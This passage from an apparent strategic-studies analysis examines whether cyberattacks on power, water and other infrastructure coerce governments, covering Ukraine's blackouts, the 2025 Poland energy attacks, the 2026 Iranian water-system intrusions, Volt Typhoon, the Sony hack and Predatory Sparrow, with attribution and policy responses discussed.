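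The blackout might also have been a message to the West. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Firm Blames Russian 'Sandworm' Hackers for Ukraine Power Outage* (2016) reported that the security company iSight Partners blamed Sandworm, a Russian hacking group that had already broken into American industrial systems, though no outages had been reported there. Eric Cornelius, a former American official in charge of protecting infrastructure, attributed the difference to "intent not capability". An American official could reasonably have taken the Ukrainian blackout as a sign of what Sandworm might do in the United States. But the group's activity in both countries doesn't show that it chose its Ukrainian targets to impress Washington.

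Some observers have suggested that hackers cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015 as revenge for sabotage a month earlier. Saboteurs had blown up pylons that carried Ukrainian electricity to Crimea, leaving most of the peninsula's roughly two million people without power. Revenge would explain the choice of target and the lack of a demand, but it can't explain the break-in. Lee and colleagues believe that the attackers entered the networks of the three electricity distributors more than six months before the blackout, and Booz Allen dated the first malicious emails to one of the distributors to May 2014. The sabotage could still have led the attackers to use their access when they did. Evidence that they had brought forward a planned date would support this, but none is public.

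A fourth possibility is that the attackers were practising. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in the legal database of CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists the purpose as unknown but considers a test most likely. If it was a test, the attackers would be expected to return with better tools, and they did so a year later. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* concluded that the developers had designed the 2016 software for use against other countries' grids too. The calls to the call centre fit this explanation less well, because they would have taught the attackers little about opening breakers, but a government might practise on an enemy that it also wanted to frighten.

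In 2019 Slowik re-examined the software used in the 2016 attack and concluded that the attackers had been trying to cause physical damage, which would mean that the attack wasn't a demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* explains that the blackout was probably meant to be only the first stage. The attackers expected operators to restore the power quickly, and they tried to disable the devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents before that happened. Restoring the power could then have damaged the equipment and caused an outage lasting months. Errors in the attackers' code prevented this, and they also reached fewer control systems than they had intended.

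Slowik's case is stronger than the others because it rests on what the attackers built. A government that wanted only to give a brief warning would not have needed to disable the protective devices. Slowik acknowledged that other safeguards might have prevented the damage even if the code had worked, but the attackers' intent would have been the same. An observer in Kyiv might have thought that the attackers deliberately stopped after an hour, when their own mistakes had limited the attack.

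The attackers' restraint in 2015 is doubtful too. They may have held back from doing something worse, but ICS-CERT assessed that they had wiped computers and ruined equipment to interfere with the recovery.

### What Kyiv, Washington and NATO did next

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first blackout, while the energy ministry waited for a formal investigation. The ministry later said that the hackers had used a Russian internet provider, but IBTimes UK's *Ukraine power outages caused by cyberattacks affected 225,000 customers, says US* reported that the ministry did not hold the Russian government responsible. iSight did not know whether Sandworm worked directly for Moscow. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included both blackouts. CISA updated its alert in July 2021 to blame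 the Russian state.

These delays probably mattered little in Kyiv, where few people would have suspected anyone else. The lack of a demand mattered more. Ukraine's leaders knew in general terms what Russia wanted, including an end to their move towards the West, but they had no reason to think that any particular concession would prevent another blackout. In terms of the previous section's model, *r* and *a* were about equal.

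Ukrainian policy did not visibly move in Russia's favour. On 1 January 2016, nine days after the first blackout, Ukraine began applying a free-trade agreement with the European Union that Moscow had long opposed. If the attackers wanted Ukraine to keep supplying Crimea with electricity, they failed, because the supply stopped around the same date and the two sides never renewed the contract. In February 2022 Ukraine disconnected its grid from Russia's, and the next month it connected to continental Europe's. Kyiv may have made an unreported concession or dropped a plan that nobody outside the government knew about.

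The United States treated the first blackout mainly as a lesson in defence. It sent a team from several agencies to Ukraine, whose government shared information openly, and then published the team's findings. The Department of Homeland Security also briefed American infrastructure operators (Atienza, 2016, *DHS Warning about Ukrainian Electric Grid Attack*). The United States announced no reprisal for either blackout. President Obama sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies less than two weeks after the second, but for interference in the American election. It is unknown whether the United States also responded covertly.

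NATO had no obligation to defend Ukraine, which was not a member. At its Warsaw summit in July 2016, the alliance recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations, alongside land, sea and air, and its members pledged to strengthen their cyber defences. The blackout probably helped the case for this, but NATO had been moving in that direction since at least 2014. The visit by the American team was an early sign that the attack had not discouraged Western governments from working with Ukraine on security, if that was what the attackers had hoped.

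The attackers lost much of their access in 2015 but kept their ability to gain more. They had revealed their methods, and investigators published advice on how to block them. Lee and colleagues warned that the attackers would probably change their approach in response. Emails carrying malicious software were still arriving in January 2016, and by the end of that year the attackers had reached a different company, at a higher level of the grid, with a new tool. Of the six organisations that the American team studied, only one had been following the recommended practices for monitoring its control networks, and it was not among the three that lost power.

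### Speed, intensity and control

The attackers spent a long time preparing for two short blackouts. If Booz Allen's dating is correct, 19 months passed between the first emails and the first outage. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that it is normal for cyber operations to achieve so little for so much effort. It classes them as a form of subversion, like planting a spy, because the attacker secretly exploits somebody else's system. An attacker who improves the speed of such an operation, the intensity of its effects or control over them usually loses some of another.

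The trade-off comes from the need for secrecy. Attackers need time to learn how a system works and find its weaknesses before they can manipulate it. If they hurry, they are more likely to make mistakes or get caught. A more ambitious effect requires interfering with more of the system, so more can go wrong. Maschmeyer pointed out in a summary for Lawfare that a victim that discovers the intruders can often stop them by fairly simple means, such as cancelling their passwords and removing their software.

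The blackouts fit a trade-off between intensity and control. In 2015 the attackers took their time and opened the breakers they intended to, but the effects were modest. In 2016, if Slowik is right, they aimed for a more intense effect and lost control of the result. Maschmeyer's summary of his research for the Modern War Institute, *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, draws on five major disruptive Russian operations in Ukraine and concludes that such operations will have modest strategic value.

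Schelling's compellent threat needs a deadline, and an attacker who can't be sure of having working access on a given date would be unwise to set one. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected in Lawfare that Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have limited utility left out several important factors (Healey 2022). Maschmeyer (2022) agreed that cyber operations can be used in many strategic contexts, but replied that they become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Forcing a government to change its foreign policy is about as important a goal as an attacker could have.

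Five operations by one country against one neighbour are little evidence for a general law. Some of the failures may reflect the habits of Russian intelligence more than anything inherent in hacking. The trade-off could also become less severe. If Sulmeyer is right that AI will ease the shortage of expert labour, attackers may be able to study a system much faster without becoming careless, though they would still lose their access if the victim found them.

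### The comparison with bombing

Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, examines Russia's whole cyber campaign against Ukraine since 2014. He borrows nuclear strategy's distinction between *counterforce* attacks, which hit an enemy's military, and *countervalue* attacks, which hit what its society depends on. Russia's cyberattacks were overwhelmingly countervalue, and he finds that they achieved no discernible political or battlefield objective. He thinks they backfired by hardening Ukrainian resolve and bringing in Western technical help.

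Wilde argues that the history of air power made this predictable. The political scientist Robert Pape concluded from more than 30 air campaigns that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians". Bombing usually made people more angry at the attacker than afraid. Thomas Griffith, an American air strategist, reviewed the bombing of electrical systems in the same wars and found that cutting off power to break civilian morale had even worked against the attacker's wider aims. Pape thought leaders kept trying because they wanted easy solutions to difficult problems, and Wilde sees the same temptation in cyberattacks.

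The analogy supports only part of Wilde's argument. If months of bombing rarely make a government give in, a few hours without electricity are unlikely to do so. But a short outage may not cause the same anger as a bombing raid, which kills people. It is also hard to tell how much Western help for Ukraine was a response to cyberattacks, since so much of it came after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

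The invasion itself is better evidence for Wilde's view. Russia would have had little reason to send in an army if its years of pressure, of which the blackouts were a small part, had made Ukraine give in. But this is evidence against the effectiveness of the campaign as a whole, and it does little to show whether the planners of either blackout had expected that attack to win a concession.

Wilde also describes an attack whose audience may have been inside Russia. In late 2023, Russian military intelligence gave up its long-running access to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, to knock out the company's service. Kyivstar restored it within days. Wilde could not tell whether the attack had contributed anything to the war beyond meeting the agency's need to be seen "doing something".

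### The grid attacks of 2022

Russian hackers attacked Ukraine's grid again after the invasion. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders, working with the security company ESET, stopped an attack that used Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 software. *Thrice Is Nice*, a slide presentation reviewing the attacks on Ukraine's electricity sector, calls their overall record "mixed". Another attack that autumn caused a power cut. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* lists it among a few exceptions to the general rule that cyber operations in the war had made no strategic difference.

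The autumn outage coincided with a wave of Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, which made it nearly useless as a separate signal. The security company Mandiant did not make the cyberattack public until November 2023, and until then most Ukrainians had good reason to blame any power cut on missiles. Ukrainian officials may have known earlier, but even they could hardly have weighed a hacked substation separately from the bombardment. The hackers may simply have been trying to add to the damage.

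### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked energy facilities across Poland, a NATO member and one of Ukraine's main supporters. Their targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because their purpose was purely destructive. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' data-wiping program.

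The attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They stopped its steam turbine, but the staff responded quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, maintenance was under way at the time, and the staff at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made an error. They reported the stoppage only for information. The national incident response team suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day. If the attackers had hit only this plant, as a warning to Poland, the government might never have noticed the warning.

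Experts disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible for the attack on Poland's grid. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* recounts that the companies ESET and Dragos first blamed Sandworm, part of Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska found that the attackers' network of hijacked devices largely matched one used by a different group, often called Static Tundra, which other investigators have linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. That group had previously shown interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by it. The Polish team could not determine whether Sandworm had also taken part. Some of the usual clues were missing because a language model had probably written most of one of the data-destroying scripts.

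On 13 July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16. Russia has denied such accusations. The dispute over which agency was involved made little difference to what Poland could have conceded, since both serve the Russian state, but again no demand is known.

Public accounts of the danger also varied. A senior Polish minister said that the country had come "very close" to a blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar number, but for the larger plant's heat customers. It also found that losing the output of all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the national grid. Governments justifying sanctions have an understandable reason to stress how bad an attack could have been, but this may make the attacker look more capable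 than it has shown itself to be.

Britain imposed sanctions on 24 people and organisations, and the EU on 13, in their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The measures covered a range of Russian activities, and OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that Centre 16 was not on the EU's list. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said, "This will not deter us from supporting Ukraine." Her statement suggests that the British government saw Russia's hostile activity as an attempt at deterrence and wanted to show that it had failed. A public promise to stand firm is easy to make, but there is no sign that the attack moved Polish or British policy towards Russia's position.

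The hackers also lost some of their access because of the attack. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the hackers had reached the smaller plant, by a route the Polish team had never seen used in a real attack. The team then published advice on closing that route, which was open at many other organisations in Poland and probably abroad.

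## Intrusions into American power and water systems

Ukraine and Poland could assume that anyone who attacked their power grids was working for Russia. Hackers from at least three hostile states, however, have broken into American utilities. Washington's interpretations of these intrusions have ranged from no message to a warning about Taiwan, which Chinese officials delivered in person.

### Two silent intrusions and a slogan

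In August and September 2013 a hacker in Iran repeatedly got into the computer that controlled the Bowman Dam, a small dam north of New York City. He could read the water level and would normally have been able to open the sluice gate, but workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance. In March 2016 the US Justice Department charged him and six other Iranians accused of attacking American banks. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* traces Iran's long history of breaking into American operational technology back to this episode. If Iran meant the intrusion as a message to the American government, it did nothing to make that clear, and most Americans learned of it only from press reports and the indictment.

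Russia's access to American energy companies was more alarming. In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI announced that Russian government hackers had been getting into these companies since at least 2016, often through smaller suppliers with weaker security, and had collected information about their control systems. The hackers could have thrown switches, a department official later told The Wall Street Journal, but they never did. In 2022 the Justice Department unsealed charges against three officers of the FSB's Centre 16, the unit that Britain and the EU later blamed for the attacks on Poland's energy facilities. American officials learned a good deal about what Russia could do, but here too they heard no demand, and the hackers had tried not to be noticed.

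In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made its screen display an anti-Israel slogan declaring all Israeli-made equipment a target. The station's crew switched to manual operation and nobody lost water. The group also attacked the same Israeli brand of controller in Britain, Ireland and Israel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The United States imposed sanctions on six officials of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command in February 2024.

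At Aliquippa, the group gave its name and its grievance, but its message was hardly addressed to the American government. A water utility could comply by buying a different brand of controller. The group may also have wanted the government to stop backing Israel's war in Gaza, but its slogan did not include that demand.

### What failed in July 2026

The attacks of July 2026 reached far more places. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a CSIS count of 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one each in five other states. The FBI confirmed incidents in at least seven states, and ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) cites sources who put the number at 12 or more by 4 August. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)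 later said it knew of more than 100 systems that hackers had targeted in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. CISA's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the CSIS count, since CSIS relied on public reports and a utility can be targeted without suffering any disruption. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall so many targets being hit at once with real effects on operations.

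Apart from the brief outage in Braham, the effects in Minnesota were small. Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb, lost devices that track water levels, pressure and alarms, but its water supply was unaffected. Officials in Maple Plain declared a state of emergency and soon decided that the immediate danger had passed.

The worst incident was in Georgia, where hackers locked operators of the Clayton County Water Authority out of their controls and shut down a pump station in the middle of the night, lowering the water pressure. The authority, which serves about 300,000 people according to Al Habtoor Research Centre, restored service within hours. CSIS rated this attack as medium in severity and all the others as low or medium-low.

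Minnesota's technology agency said that it had no active requests for residents to change how they used drinking water, though news reports about boil-water notices can give the impression that Minnesotans had to boil theirs. Braham had, however, asked its residents to use less water while the plant was down. The only boil-water notice that reporters tie to a named utility is the one in Clayton County. There may have been others, because *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites American officials who spoke of notices at "some utilities".

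Accounts of flooding differ too. CSIS credited manual controls and stored water with preventing it, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes a joint alert in which the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that tampering had caused flooding and loss of pressure. CSIS may have meant flooding on a larger scale. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reported that officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

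The danger depended on what the hackers could do next, and a hundred targets may be less serious than it sounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), four in five American community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together they supply only 7% of customers. Most water systems are also unconnected to one another, so a hacker who stops one town's pumps has to attack the next town's separately, whereas an attack on electricity transmission could affect several states.

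Larger systems are also vulnerable. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 of them and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which together serve about 26.6 million people. The Clayton County case is modest confirmation that hackers can disrupt a fairly large utility. CISA had also warned on 22 July that Iranian hackers had tampered with controllers in a way that let equipment become unsafe without alerting the operators. Doing that at a big treatment plant could cause far more harm than stopping a pump. But no public account of the July attacks describes such harm, so a reader of the news in Washington would have had to imagine most of the threatened damage.

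Small Wars Journal gives two possible explanations for the low level of harm. Iran may have been displaying its capability while holding back, or it may have gone further than before and roughly reached the limit of what it could do. Nikita Shah of CSIS suggests instead that hackers in a war had little time and took whatever was easy. This fits the evidence at least as well. She notes that Russian hackers in Ukraine reused the same destructive software against one target after another to keep up their pace. If her explanation is right, Iran's hackers chose speed over intensity, in Maschmeyer's terms. The low level of harm was then not a signal, because they had no stronger option to hold back.

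### How far Washington went in blaming Iran

American agencies were more cautious about blaming Iran for the July attacks than they had been earlier in the year. The war began on 28 February, and intrusions at water and energy companies followed soon after. In April the EPA, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a joint warning about Iranian-affiliated attacks. Within days of the July attacks, officials told reporters that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) noted that CISA's updated warning about Iranian hackers still left out the Minnesota attacks.

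The caution had some basis. CPO Magazine raised the possibility that somebody who wanted to inflame the war had imitated Iranian methods, and default passwords are available to anyone. But an unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guards and that it was "almost certainly a result of the war". On 13 August GZERO Media (2026) reported that no American agency had formally blamed Iran.

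The government then acted against Iranian hackers, mostly over other intrusions. On 18 August prosecutors charged 17 people at an Iranian company with breaking into universities, businesses and government agencies, according to ABC News' *17 Iranians charged in US cyber theft campaign, federal prosecutors say* (2026). Six days later the Treasury sanctioned at least six men it accused of hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry, which is separate from the Revolutionary Guards. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*, describes the sanctions as part of a wider package meant to pressure Iran while the United States tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

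The closest thing to an official accusation came on 3 September, when the State Department offered $10 million for information about Amir Yaryab, the head of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command, who it said controlled the operations of CyberAv3ngers. *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the department as accusing such groups of attacking civilian infrastructure worldwide, which could include Minnesota, though the department did not mention it. CyberAv3ngers had by then claimed the Minnesota attacks, so anyone who accepted both that claim and the State Department's account of the group could conclude that the Guards' cyber command was responsible.

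### A warning the president would not acknowledge

President Trump had already publicly blamed Minnesota's officials instead. At a cabinet meeting at Camp David on 31 July, a day after the intelligence assessment became public, he called them incompetent and said, "Iran's got bigger problems than worrying about Minnesota." Governor Tim Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who was responsible.

Trump may have believed what he said, seen a chance to attack a political opponent, or, as Shah suggests, been protecting the talks with Iran. In each case the attackers had the same problem, because the person with the most power to change American policy towards Iran had announced that Iran had sent him no message.

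Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can protect themselves from a threat by being unable to receive it. A racketeer, for example, can't sell protection to a shopkeeper he can't find. This defense works only if the racketeer knows that the shopkeeper never heard the threat. Trump plainly had heard about the attacks, so his denial could not protect him this way, though it could spare him from having to answer a threat in public.

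Such a denial can help or hurt a coercer. A leader who says that no foreign attack took place can later concede without seeming to give in to one, which lowers *C*, the cost of conceding in the earlier model. But he can also refuse more easily, because voters who blame their own water department have little reason to demand peace with Iran. The attacker also can't tell from the denial whether the leader missed the warning, disbelieved it or was privately considering it. The obvious remedies are to claim the attack openly or to do something worse. CyberAv3ngers openly claimed the attack, though nobody has shown that Trump's remark was the reason.

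A deniable attack works as a threat only if the target is willing to treat it as one. The hackers' anonymity protected them from retaliation, but it also gave Trump a way to ignore them. He could hardly have blamed a state governor for a missile. In Poland, staff at a heating plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, whereas the US government had an intelligence assessment that Trump dismissed.

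The main audience may have been the American public rather than the president. Jake Braun, the former White House official who called the attacks a shot across the bow, thought one of Iran's aims was to make Americans doubt that their government could provide basic services during a divisive war. If so, the public quarrel between Trump and Walz helped the attackers. Walz used the attack to argue that there was "no plan to win a war with Iran". Small Wars Journal argues that it was no coincidence that so many victims were in Minnesota, given the state's prominence in that year's elections and Trump's habit of blaming its government.

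The concentration in Minnesota may have a more mundane explanation. The security expert Joshua Corman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the same equipment is used everywhere, so he would expect similar weaknesses in all 50 states. Many small utilities also leave their security settings to outside contractors, some of whom use default passwords. One careless contractor with many customers in Minnesota could explain the cluster, as could a state government that was unusually quick to find and report attacks. Braham's mayor, Nate George, thought the hackers had gone after exposed equipment and had no particular interest in his town.

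On the first of the four tests, American officials had a fairly good idea who was responsible but only a general idea of what the attackers wanted. American policy did not visibly soften. Four weeks after the attacks, the Treasury was adding sanctions and the administration was still trying to reopen the strait.

The attacks had more effect on the debate about defence, but the response was still limited. The main association of American waterworks asked for more cybersecurity money from Congress, which was already considering several bills, including one to create or expand grants for water systems. The EPA had tried in 2023 to make states check the cybersecurity of waterworks, then withdrew the rule after three states and some water industry groups sued. Lee doubted that another attack would overcome such resistance. His doubt supports Libicki's point that a government may be unable to get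 local operators to make even a cheap repair.

The United States has not publicly linked any retaliation to the July attacks, but it was already fighting Iran and could have responded with an extra airstrike or a secret cyber operation.

The hackers probably kept much of their ability. In August Greig cited a Telegraph report that Iranian hackers had shut down a small British power plant for four days, although nobody lost power. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks called this a major escalation because an intruder who reaches the controls of a turbine or boiler can create a serious safety risk. The same month the FBI and the NSA warned that unnamed hackers were targeting a type of controller widely used in the energy, water and agricultural industries.

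### What the agencies found in Volt Typhoon's case

China's hackers tried much harder to stay hidden, but American officials heard a clearer message from China than from anyone else. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had been breaking into infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. Guam is an American island in the western Pacific with large air and naval bases, which the United States would probably need in a war over Taiwan.

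CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries published a fuller account in February 2024. The agencies had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the hackers had kept their access to some of these for at least five years. The hackers used stolen accounts and the victims' own administrative tools, so there was little malicious software to find. They also hid their traffic by passing it through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices.

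One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies electricity and water. The FBI alerted its managers shortly before Thanksgiving in 2023. Dragos, which helped investigate, found that the hackers had been inside the utility's network for more than 300 days and had taken information about the layout and operation of the local grid.

The American agencies said with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure. Many of the victims, such as a small town's electricity department, had little of interest to a spy, but the layout of a town's grid would help somebody planning to turn off its power. The hackers kept renewing their access without stealing much, and they looked for routes from office networks to operational technology.

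This is still an inference from what the hackers chose to break into. Nobody has publicly linked Volt Typhoon to an outage, and hackers preparing for sabotage behave much like spies until they disrupt something. China denied responsibility, and in 2024 one of its cybersecurity agencies claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. Even so, the agencies' explanation that the hackers were preparing for sabotage accounts for the choice of victims better than spying does.

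It is unclear how China meant to use the access. Shutting down ports and the power supply of military bases would delay American forces, which is coercion by denial at most and may just be part of fighting a war. Cutting off water to ordinary towns would punish civilians. In their 2024 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies expected China to consider both kinds of attack if it thought a major conflict was near, to slow the deployment of troops, cause panic and discourage the United States from fighting.

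### The meeting in Geneva

In December 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss cybersecurity. The Wall Street Journal described the meeting the following April. The Americans told the Chinese that hiding in civilian infrastructure was dangerous and that the United States could regard it as an act of war. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, responded with indirect and somewhat ambiguous remarks that connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. A former American official told the newspaper that most of the American delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

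This account comes from one newspaper and from the American side. The American delegates already believed that China was responsible, so they were inclined to hear an admission, and Chinese diplomats complain about American support for Taiwan at almost every opportunity. But Chinese officials had usually denied accusations about Volt Typhoon or blamed somebody else, and the change surprised the Americans. Dakota Cary, an expert on Chinese hacking, told the newspaper that an official would probably say such a thing only on instructions from the top of the government.

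If the delegates understood Wang correctly, China did roughly what Poznansky and Perkoski would advise. It told the Americans privately that it was responsible and why, but continued to deny everything in public, so neither government had to take a public stand. The message also came from a diplomat representing his government, unlike a post on Telegram. But Wang set no deadline and did not say how much American support for Taiwan would be too much. He is not reported to have offered to withdraw the hackers if American policy changed, so the Americans had little assurance that a concession would make their utilities safer.

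### Whether hidden access can deter

Access can't frighten a target that doesn't know about it. Before 2023, China's reputation for skilled hacking might have made an American official hesitate to defend Taiwan, but it would have done so whether or not hackers had access to the utility in Littleton. Volt Typhoon's efforts to avoid detection suggest that its main purpose was to have the access ready for a war. This fits Green and Long's reasoning that a country should hide a military capability if the enemy could counter it once it knew.

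China may have expected its intrusions to be discovered eventually and been content with that. An intruder that breaks into dozens of organisations over several years has to assume that one of them will notice. When American agencies then publish an alarming description of what they found, they provide credible evidence of the intruder's capability without it having to cut off anyone's power. There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders planned to benefit from discovery in this way, and Wang did not make his remarks until 19 months after Microsoft's report.

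American agencies found some of the access but could not be sure they had found all of it. This eases the problem Gartzke and Lindsay identified, that making a threat specific enough to be believed also shows the target what to repair. American officials knew how the hackers worked, and China's aims were clear enough, but the officials could not list every network that needed cleaning. This uncertainty gave the remaining access some value as a threat even though the United States was trying hard to remove it.

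### Taiwan policy after the warning

American support for Taiwan continued. In the month of the Geneva meeting, President Biden authorised up to $571 million in military aid for the island. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that Trump had declined to approve more than $400 million in aid that summer, while he was negotiating with China over trade. The trade talks are enough to explain that decision without attributing it to Volt Typhoon. A year after Biden's authorisation, the Trump administration approved arms sales worth about $11 billion, the largest package Taiwan had ever received.

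This is evidence against the idea that China compelled the United States to reduce its support, but it is much weaker evidence about deterrence. China would most want to prevent American intervention in a war over Taiwan, and there has been no such war. An American president could sell Taiwan missiles every year and still decide, on the day of an invasion, that defending it was not worth blackouts at home. Neither government can observe whether the threat works before then.

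The known American response to the intrusions was mostly defensive. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI obtained court orders and removed the hackers' software from hundreds of the hijacked routers. The agencies also publicly named China and told utilities what to look for. The United States did not publicly retaliate after the Geneva meeting. Volt Typhoon had given it less to retaliate for than the hackers of July 2026 did, because Volt Typhoon had not stopped any pumps.

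Officials and outside experts disagree about how much access China still has. Kristina Walter of the NSA said in July 2025 that the campaign had "really failed", because the hackers had wanted to stay unnoticed in American networks for a very long time and had not managed to. In early 2026 Lee said that they were still active and still getting into American utilities. Both could be right if the hackers lost much of their old access and found new ways in. Many small utilities lack the staff and equipment to search for such intruders, so some could not tell whether the hackers were in their networks.

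## Cyberattacks that were claimed or carried a demand

Hackers who attack power and water systems have rarely made a demand, so it is hard to say whether their targets gave in. But some have claimed their attacks and given a reason, and a few have made a demand specific enough that outsiders could check whether the target met it.

### Sony and *The Interview*

In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing the studio's emails, salary records and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. At first the hackers asked for money. In December they told Sony not to release the film, and on 16 December they threatened cinemas that planned to show it, invoking the attacks of 11 September 2001. The big American cinema chains dropped the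 film, and the next day Sony cancelled the release. The hackers then told the studio that its data would be safe as long as the film never appeared in any form.

UC San Diego's *This Comedy Writes its Own Sequel as Tragedy* (2014), published on the day of the cancellation, called the operation the first major and successful use of hacking to change somebody's behaviour in a very public way. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, and President Obama said that Sony had made a mistake. Sony reversed its decision four days later, less than a week after the cancellation. It released the film online and in about 300 independent cinemas at Christmas, and nobody attacked the cinemas.

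Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, argues that the operation against Sony still partly worked. He says a cyberattack coerces by harming the target and destabilising its leadership until giving in does less harm than resisting. The attack did $80 million of damage to Sony and led a top executive to step down. Sharp also thinks that fewer people saw the film as a result, but his estimate depends heavily on how full the cinemas would have been. He estimates that about three million people paid to watch it over the holiday weekend, compared with 3.6 million if Sony had shown it on 2,000 screens with half the seats full. If only two-fifths of the seats had been full, the film would have lost no viewers.

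Sharp anticipates the objection that Sony was a company, and replies that the case shows how a state can coerce somebody weaker. That is fair, but it makes Sony a poor guide to what a government would do, because a studio can drop one comedy without changing the rest of its business.

It is also unclear how much the hacking contributed, because the cinemas pulled out after a threat of violence. *Cyberspace Extortion*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, describes the affair as a mixture of cyber and psychological warfare that threatened to spill over into physical terrorism. American officials said they had no credible evidence of a plot against cinemas. Breaking into the film studio probably made people take the hackers more seriously, although it did not prove that they could bomb a cinema.

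The American response was quick and mild. According to 38 North's *Talking Loud and Carrying a Small Stick* (2015), the FBI named North Korea within a month, which was unprecedented speed, and the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean entities and ten people on 2 January 2015. Sharp considers the sanctions mostly symbolic. North Korea's internet connections also failed for several hours in late December, but nobody has established why. The hackers' demand may have made the response harsher, because an attacker who states a demand also gives the target's government a principle to defend. Obama justified the sanctions partly on the grounds that the attackers had tried to restrict free expression, according to Axelrod's *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022).

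### Predatory Sparrow's advertised restraint

A group called Predatory Sparrow has made an unusual effort to tell the public that it limited the harm from its attacks on Iran. It presents itself as an activist group. Iranian officials have blamed Israel and the United States, and many outside experts suspect Israel, which has never acknowledged a connection.

In October 2021 the group disrupted the card system that Iranians use to buy subsidised petrol, affecting about 4,300 filling stations. In June 2022 it attacked three steel companies and published a video that appears to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire at a Khuzestan Steel plant, shortly after workers had left the area. The group said it had acted carefully to protect innocent people, and Khuzestan Steel said it had prevented structural damage. In December 2023 the group attacked the fuel system again, and Iran's oil minister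 said about 70% of filling stations were out of service. The group said it had warned the emergency services beforehand and had left some stations working although it could have stopped them all.

Outsiders could not tell whether the attackers behind the outages in Ukraine and Minnesota held back or did as much as they could. The group tried to settle that question about its own attacks, but its claims are hard to check. Iran's emergency services would know whether anybody had warned them. A filling station that kept working, however, may have escaped by luck rather than because the group spared it. The steel video is better evidence, if it is genuine, because it shows people leaving the floor before the fire.

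Predatory Sparrow also showed that it could repeat an attack. It disrupted the same fuel system twice in 26 months, even though the first attack had given Iranian engineers a strong reason to secure it. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that attackers lose a capability by revealing it, but in this case any loss was temporary.

The group was vaguer about its aims than about its own restraint. It described the 2023 attack as a response to aggression by Iran and its allies in the region, and warned Iran's supreme leader that playing with fire has a price. Iran's government could take this as a demand to restrain the militias it supports, but could not tell how much restraint would be enough. No restraint was visible afterward. The Houthis in Yemen went on attacking ships, and in April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel after an airstrike killed Iranian generals in Damascus.

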